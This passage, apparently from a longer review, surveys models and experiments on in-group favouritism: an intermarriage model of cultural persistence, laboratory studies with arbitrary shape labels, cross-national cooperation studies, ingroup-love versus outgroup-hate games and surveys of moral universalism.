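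Suppose a minority makes up 30% of both sexes, men propose, and 10% of the men in each group want to marry out. If all the women prefer their own group, 10% of minority members marry out but only about 4% of the majority do, because each mixed couple includes one person from each group. Half of the parents in mixed couples come from the minority, but only 30% of these couples' children join it. If same-group couples always pass on their culture, the minority shrinks to 28.8% in the next generation and eventually disappears.

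Hiller and colleagues prove that this happens however few people want to marry out, as long as some do in both sexes and both groups. The proof also assumes that same-group couples teach equally well whatever their group's size. If nobody who proposes wants to marry out, both cultures persist. They also persist if all members of just one group insist on marrying within it, since nobody can marry into that group without its members' consent.

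The minority's prospects improve if its parents try harder. Suppose that same-group couples succeed with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is their group's share. The minority in the example then grows from 30% to about 37% in one generation, despite the mixed marriages. In general, two equal groups are stable if

*h*/(1 − *h*) > 1/*ε*,

where *h* is the share of proposers who want to marry within their group. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which teaching success rises when a group's share falls by 1%, measured where the groups are equal. It is 1 in this example, so more than half of proposers must want to marry within the group. The following outcomes assume that the two groups have the same *h* and that some of those who receive proposals also prefer their own group.

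| Proposers who want to marry within the group | Teaching does not depend on group size | Success rate is 1 − *r* |
|---|---|---|
| All | Both groups persist, in proportions that depend on where they started | The groups become equal |
| 60% | The majority absorbs the minority | The groups become equal |
| 30% | The majority absorbs the minority | A minority of 30% persists |
| None | The majority absorbs the minority | The majority absorbs the minority |

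A culture can survive much intermarriage if its remaining same-group families put enough effort into teaching it to their children. The group more open to intermarriage risks becoming the minority. If 70% of one group and 20% of the other want to marry within their group, the two may become equal in size, or the second may shrink to 20% of the population, depending on where they start.

The outcome can also depend on who proposes. If all men want to marry within their group but some women do not, and teaching does not depend on group size, both cultures persist when men propose, but the majority absorbs the minority when women propose. Even a slight surplus of men has much the same effect as letting women propose, because men must then compete for wives.

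Hiller and colleagues connect their results to several historical cases. The Xianbei, a nomadic people who ruled northern China as the Northern Wei dynasty, married more than half of their princesses to Han Chinese men and lost their separate identity. The Mongol and Manchu dynasties discouraged such marriages, and both peoples remain distinct. Chinese minorities blended into Buddhist Thailand but remained separate in Indonesia and Malaysia, where Islam was a strong obstacle to intermarriage.

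These cases fit the model but do not isolate the effect of marriage, since the Northern Wei also forced Xianbei officials to speak and write Chinese, and the Mongols have a country of their own. Hiller and colleagues acknowledge that politics and economic conditions probably shape the wish to marry within the group. In their model, however, the share of each group with that wish stays fixed even as the group gains or loses members. The model therefore shows how a parochial preference affects a culture, but not whether the preference itself would last.

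## What experiments and surveys show

Hiller and colleagues assume that a certain share of people want to marry within their group, without asking where this preference comes from. In the laboratory, researchers can watch people who start with no preference for partners from their own group develop one. "Own kind" here means the visible group, except in a possible experiment on partner choice, where it means preference type.

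### How a meaningless label came to predict behaviour

In *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008) let players choose partners by shapes that at first had no meaning. Each population had ten players, split into two pools of five. Players chose between two behaviours, A and B, and did best when they made the same choice as their partner. A paid more in one pool, and B paid more in the other.

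| | Both choose A | Both choose B | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 41 points each | 21 points each | 1 point each |
| Second pool | 21 points each | 41 points each | 1 point each |

Players never learned which pool they were in. Each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. Every player chose a behaviour and a shape, either a triangle or a circle.
2. One random player from each pool moved to the other, and nobody knew who had moved.
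3. Every player asked either for a random partner with the same shape or for any random partner. Both kinds came from the player's current pool.
4. Players received their payoffs, which did not depend on shape.

After a move, a player who had done well by choosing A could be among people who chose B. Asking for a partner with the same shape would help only if people with that shape tended to behave alike.

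A weak link between shape and behaviour can arise by accident. Suppose that 80% of the first pool choose A and 60% have triangles, while 20% of the second pool choose A and 40% have triangles. Shape and behaviour are unrelated within each pool. But if the two pools are the same size and mix, 56% of the people who choose A have triangles, compared with 44% of those who choose B.

The link between shape and behaviour grows only if people keep both or change both, because changing only one weakens it. Players tended to change both or neither, especially after earning 41 points, when they usually kept both.

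In a control version, players received a new random shape every round, so shapes could not come to predict behaviour. Throughout, about half of these players asked for a partner with their own shape, as they would if they were indifferent. In the main version, the link between shape and behaviour was no stronger than in the control at first, but it was much stronger by the last five rounds, when 87% of players asked for their own shape. Players in the main version averaged 27.5 points per round, compared with 20.8 in the control.

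Favouring one's own shape could earn a player more points. A player in the first pool who chooses A gets 41 points if their partner also chooses A and 1 point otherwise. If 75% of possible partners choose A, a random partner brings an average of 31 points. If 95% of those with the player's own shape choose A, asking for a partner of that shape brings an average of 39.

### What people would give up for their own label

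In the first experiment, players lost nothing by asking for a partner with the same shape, so those in the control may have been indifferent or mildly preferred their own shape. Efferson and colleagues therefore ran three versions of a second experiment, in which players lost 1 point whenever they asked for a partner with the same shape and got one.

| Version | Did shapes come to predict behaviour? | Requests for the same shape in later rounds |
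|---|---|---|
| Same rules as before, apart from the fee | Yes | 55–60% |
| Matching on A or B brings 21 points in both pools | No, because everyone soon chose A | 15–25% |
| Players keep their first shape for all 80 rounds | No | 15–25% |

Most players favoured their own shape only when it helped them predict a partner's behaviour. In the second version, most would not give up even 1 point, about 5% of what a matching pair earned. They treated shapes much as people treat labels in Wang and Wu's model, where a label matters only for the information it gives. Efferson and colleagues add that a few players may have weakly preferred their own shape even when it was useless.

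Marks people cannot change, such as skin colour, can be a good guide to behaviour where people rarely move, or where children get both their mark and their behaviour from the same parent, as in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation. In the third version of the experiment, by contrast, each player had a one in five chance of moving in every round, or about 16 moves in total, and a permanent shape could not change to reflect these moves.

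The game also gave players no reason to deceive each other, since both partners wanted to match. In the donation game, an egoist would gain by adopting the cooperators' shape, just as mimics gained by copying Robson's secret handshake. Efferson and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to cooperation when a society could settle on any of several norms. But they say that people need a shared interest in telling each other apart, which egoists and cooperators often lack.

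Efferson and colleagues suggest that if similar conditions were common in the past, people might have evolved a rather inflexible preference for others with the same marks. Their experiment shows how such a preference could become beneficial, but it gives little sign that the players already had a strong one, at least when the marks were shapes.

### The size of in-group favouritism

In most experiments on in-group favouritism, researchers choose the pairs and measure how people treat their partners. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of 212 such experiments and found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (*d* = 0.32). If cooperation is normally distributed in both cases, a random person paired with an insider cooperates more than a random person paired with an outsider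 about 59% of the time.

Some of this favouritism may come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return. Balliet and colleagues found a favouritism effect of only 0.19 in situations such as the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say. The effect was 0.42 in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each person's result depends on both choices. People also expected more cooperation from insiders, with an effect of 0.41.

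Two other findings support this. Favouritism was stronger when both partners knew they belonged to the same group than when only one did. People have less reason to expect special treatment from a partner who doesn't know they share a group. Favouritism was also stronger when partners chose at the same time than when one chose after the other. Someone who has already seen what their partner did doesn't need to guess it from the partner's group.

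The smaller effect in dictator games suggests that expected cooperation is not the whole explanation. But the games differ in other ways too, so subtracting 0.19 from 0.42 would not measure how much expected cooperation matters. People may also bring habits to the laboratory from places where insiders do return favours.

### Favouring fellow citizens in 42 nations

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, studied 18,411 people online. Each participant made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner, and did not learn what their partners did. Participants started each decision with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and the partner received double what the participant gave. Partners were from the same nation, from another nation, or of unknown nationality.

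People gave more to partners from their own nation than to others. The average effect was 0.22, and national figures ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Most choices were hypothetical, but some participants in Brazil, India and Poland received real money, and payment made no significant difference to favouritism there.

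Expectations also explained part of the favouritism in Romano and colleagues' study. In their regressions, the estimate for favouritism is 0.29, of which 0.06 operates through higher expectations of fellow citizens. This is about a fifth, if the two figures are on the same scale. However, participants reported their expectations after making each decision, so some may have adjusted them to justify it.

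Concern for reputation explained less than the researchers had predicted. In half of the decisions, participants knew that their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. They gave more to everyone in these decisions, but favoured fellow citizens no more than in private. This is evidence against the idea that people favour insiders mainly to protect their standing, as they do in Pęski and Szentes's model. The evidence is limited because, with pseudonyms, no participant had to face neighbours who knew whom they had helped.

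Favouritism varied far more between individuals than between nations. It was weaker among people with more education and stronger among men. Romano and colleagues found no significant link between favouritism and a nation's rule of law, religiosity, kinship norms or history of infectious disease.

This similarity could come from a disposition that everyone inherited, or from things modern nations have in common, such as schools and sports teams that encourage people to identify with their country. Because nations are recent, people must at least learn that their nation is the group that matters. A small bias towards fellow citizens would look the same in this experiment whether it began with help for relatives, wars between groups or the efforts of parents. Such experiments can therefore show how strong the bias is today, but not which selection process produced it.

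### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

People may cooperate more with insiders because they are especially kind to them or because they are hostile to everyone else. Balliet and colleagues and Romano and colleagues attribute the extra cooperation mainly to kindness toward insiders. But as Romano and colleagues acknowledge, the prisoner's dilemma is not ideal for studying the wish to do harm. A player can refuse to help an outsider but cannot pay to hurt one.

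In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that separates the motive to help one's own group from the motive to harm another. Players belong to one of two groups and can keep their money or contribute it to a pool. One pool helps the player's group and harms the other group. A second helps the player's group just as much and has no effect on the other group. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that the rate of contribution to the harmful pool was about 30% when it was the only one, and about 6% when players could also use the harmless one. Later experiments gave similar results when the groups played repeatedly, even if they had a history of conflict in the game.

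Those groups existed only in the laboratory. Weisel and Böhm repeated the test with 395 fans of four German football clubs and 1,550 students who supported German political parties, all playing in groups of three. They also added a version in which nobody could do harm, and contributors chose between a pool that helped both groups and one that helped only their own. Both pools required the same contribution and helped the contributor's own group equally, so those who chose the second withheld help from the other group that would have cost them nothing extra.

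When fans could harm the other group, 23% did, and 56% helped their own group without harming the other. When they could help the other group for free, 53% did, and 35% helped only their own group. The rest kept their money. Rivalry made fans less willing to help, and 60% withheld free help from supporters of their club's fiercest rival. But fans harmed rivals about as often as they harmed another group that supported the same club, so hatred of a rival cannot explain most of the harm.

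The students were most hostile to supporters of the National Democratic Party, a far-right party that they saw as morally different from their own. About half of contributors chose to harm this group, and 85% of contributors withheld free help from it. Weisel and Böhm conclude that moral conflict encourages hostility. However, three later preregistered experiments with a related game found that groups based on moral beliefs showed stronger favouritism but no greater hostility. The students may have been reacting to this party in particular.

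These experiments offer more support for models in which people refuse to deal with outsiders than for models in which people attack them. In the donation game, for instance, Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating residents can resist newcomers just by withholding cooperation from them. Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists must risk their lives in a fight, but a choice about €40 made in safety is a poor test of how people would behave in a war.

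*Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people are less inclined to harm outsiders when they also have the option of helping them. Individuals in Choi and Bowles's simulation cannot help outsiders when their groups are hostile.

Choi and Bowles also predict that altruism and parochialism evolve together. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, assigned 4,846 online workers to random teams. Those who gave more money to a stranger in a dictator game identified less strongly with their own team relative to the other. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation help members of their own group, while the dictator game measured generosity to strangers, which might be expected to go with less parochialism.

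### People who are partly insiders

Most models divide people into insiders and outsiders, but neighbours may share a language and not a religion. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) used an experiment with 376 participants from two German universities to study how people treat such intermediate groups.

The experiment used four marks of group membership: a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, the participant's university, attendance at the same online session, and membership of the same small team. Insiders shared all four marks with the participant, an intermediate group shared one or two, and outsiders shared none.

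Participants put coins into cups that belonged to different groups. In each round, they were to mentally choose a cup, roll a die at home and let the result decide where the coin went. With three cups, each should have received about a third of the coins. Nobody else could see the chosen cup or the die, so participants could secretly favour a group, but they could not keep the coins.

The following table gives each group's gain or loss in the second half of the experiment, compared with the number of coins it should have received.

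| Marks that the intermediate group shared with insiders | Insiders | Intermediate group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting and university, group introduced halfway | +17.8% | −2.9% | −14.9% |
| Painting and university, group present from the start | +14.3% | −1.0% | −13.5% |
| University only | +22.4% | −11.0% | −11.4% |
| Painting only | +17.6% | −10.5% | −7.1% |

Houf and Schwieren conclude that people treat members of an intermediate group neutrally if they have enough in common with their own group, and otherwise treat them like any other outsiders. In another version, the intermediate group shared the painting preference and the session but not the university. It lost 7.5%, which was not clearly different from either neutral treatment or the treatment of outsiders.

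The evidence for a threshold is weak. The difference between −2.9% and −11.0% is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Houf and Schwieren acknowledge that the experiment, with about 60 people in each version, could not reliably detect differences between versions. People also took time to make finer distinctions. When the intermediate group was present from the start, it lost 8.0% in the first half, nearly as much as outsiders did.

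The evidence that people favour insiders is stronger. Participants chose in secret, and their choices could not affect what they received, so neither reputation nor a direct return can explain the favouritism. However, the amounts were small, as an extra 17.8% came to less than two 10-cent coins over 30 rounds. Participants also gave up none of their own money, so the experiment does not show that they would accept a material loss to favour insiders.

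### Universalism around the world

Some surveys measure universalism, the extent to which people treat strangers and members of their own groups alike. *How to properly measure moral universalism*, by Boyer Kassem and Duchene, describes a common method, in which people divide a hypothetical $100 between two others, such as a stranger and a fellow believer. Someone who splits the money evenly is more universalist than someone who gives the fellow believer $80.

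*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) used nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries. Universalism varied with age and religiosity and was associated with many left-wing political views, although these patterns differed between cultures. In more universalist countries, people trusted a wider circle of others. *Moral Universalism*, a 2022 working paper by Cappelen and colleagues on the same data, reported large differences in universalism within and between countries. Nearly all of the variation reflected people's moral views about how to treat different relationships.

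Romano and colleagues, by contrast, found that nations differed little, but they measured something different. They asked people how much of their own money they would give to one partner at a time, and considered only nationality. The universalism surveys covered many kinds of relationship and asked people to divide money between others. An egoist loses nothing by splitting that money evenly, and so may appear as universalist as a universal cooperator. People might also give more to a stranger because they imagine the stranger is poorer.

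*Moral universalism* (Lane, 2026) tested universalism with real money in dictator and trust games, using 17 groups across five kinds of identity. As in the surveys, people differed widely and were moderately consistent across contexts. But they were less consistent across different kinds of identity than earlier studies had found. Someone who favours people of the same religion may not favour those of the same nationality to the same degree. This result fits poorly with any theory that treats parochialism as a single trait, but fits better with models in which people favour others with one particular mark.

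Cappelen and colleagues also found tentative signs in the surveys that experience with democracy makes people more universalist. If so, people learn at least part of their attitude to outsiders, and that attitude can change faster than genetic selection would allow. But the finding does not show whether more universalist people had greater material success, were more often imitated, or taught their children more effectively.

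### When both partners must agree

In these studies, only the players in Efferson and colleagues' experiment had any say in whom they met. Experiments that assign partners can miss a parochial preference, because someone who would never choose an outsider might still treat every assigned partner alike. And someone who is more generous to insiders might still be happy to work with anybody.

Even in Efferson and colleagues' experiment, a player could ask for someone with a triangle, but that person could not refuse, whereas stable matching depends on mutual consent. Friendships and marriages require consent, but data on them make preference hard to separate from opportunity.

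In the partner-choice experiment outlined earlier, the researchers could ask people, after pairs had settled by consent, whether they would give up €1 so that their partner gained €1.50. They could also offer the same choice for a person in another pair. If people applied their preferences to these new choices, Wang and Wu's four types would answer as follows.

| Preference type | Gives up €1 for the partner? | Gives up €1 for someone of another type? |
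|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No | No |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes |
| Morally constrained selfish | Yes | Yes |
| Parochial efficient | Yes | Has no reason to |

The comparison would work best if the other person clearly had a different preference type. If types were hidden, parochial efficient people might give to a stranger in case the stranger was of their own type.

Fondness that develops between partners would produce the same pattern as parochial efficiency. To distinguish the two, the researchers could assign some pairs at random and have them play the same game. If people in assigned pairs cared as much about their partners as people in equally successful chosen pairs did, fondness would be the likelier explanation. If people in the chosen pairs showed a larger difference between how much they cared about their partners and about others, that would suggest that preferences had influenced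 who paired with whom.

Adding arbitrary shapes would help separate the two meanings of "own kind". Suppose the researchers grouped people by the preferences they had shown in earlier choices, assigned triangles and circles in the same proportions within each group, and let everyone see both the shapes and the earlier choices. People who cared about preference type would look for partners who had chosen as they did, whatever their shape. People who cared about the visible group would accept even a selfish partner who shared their shape.
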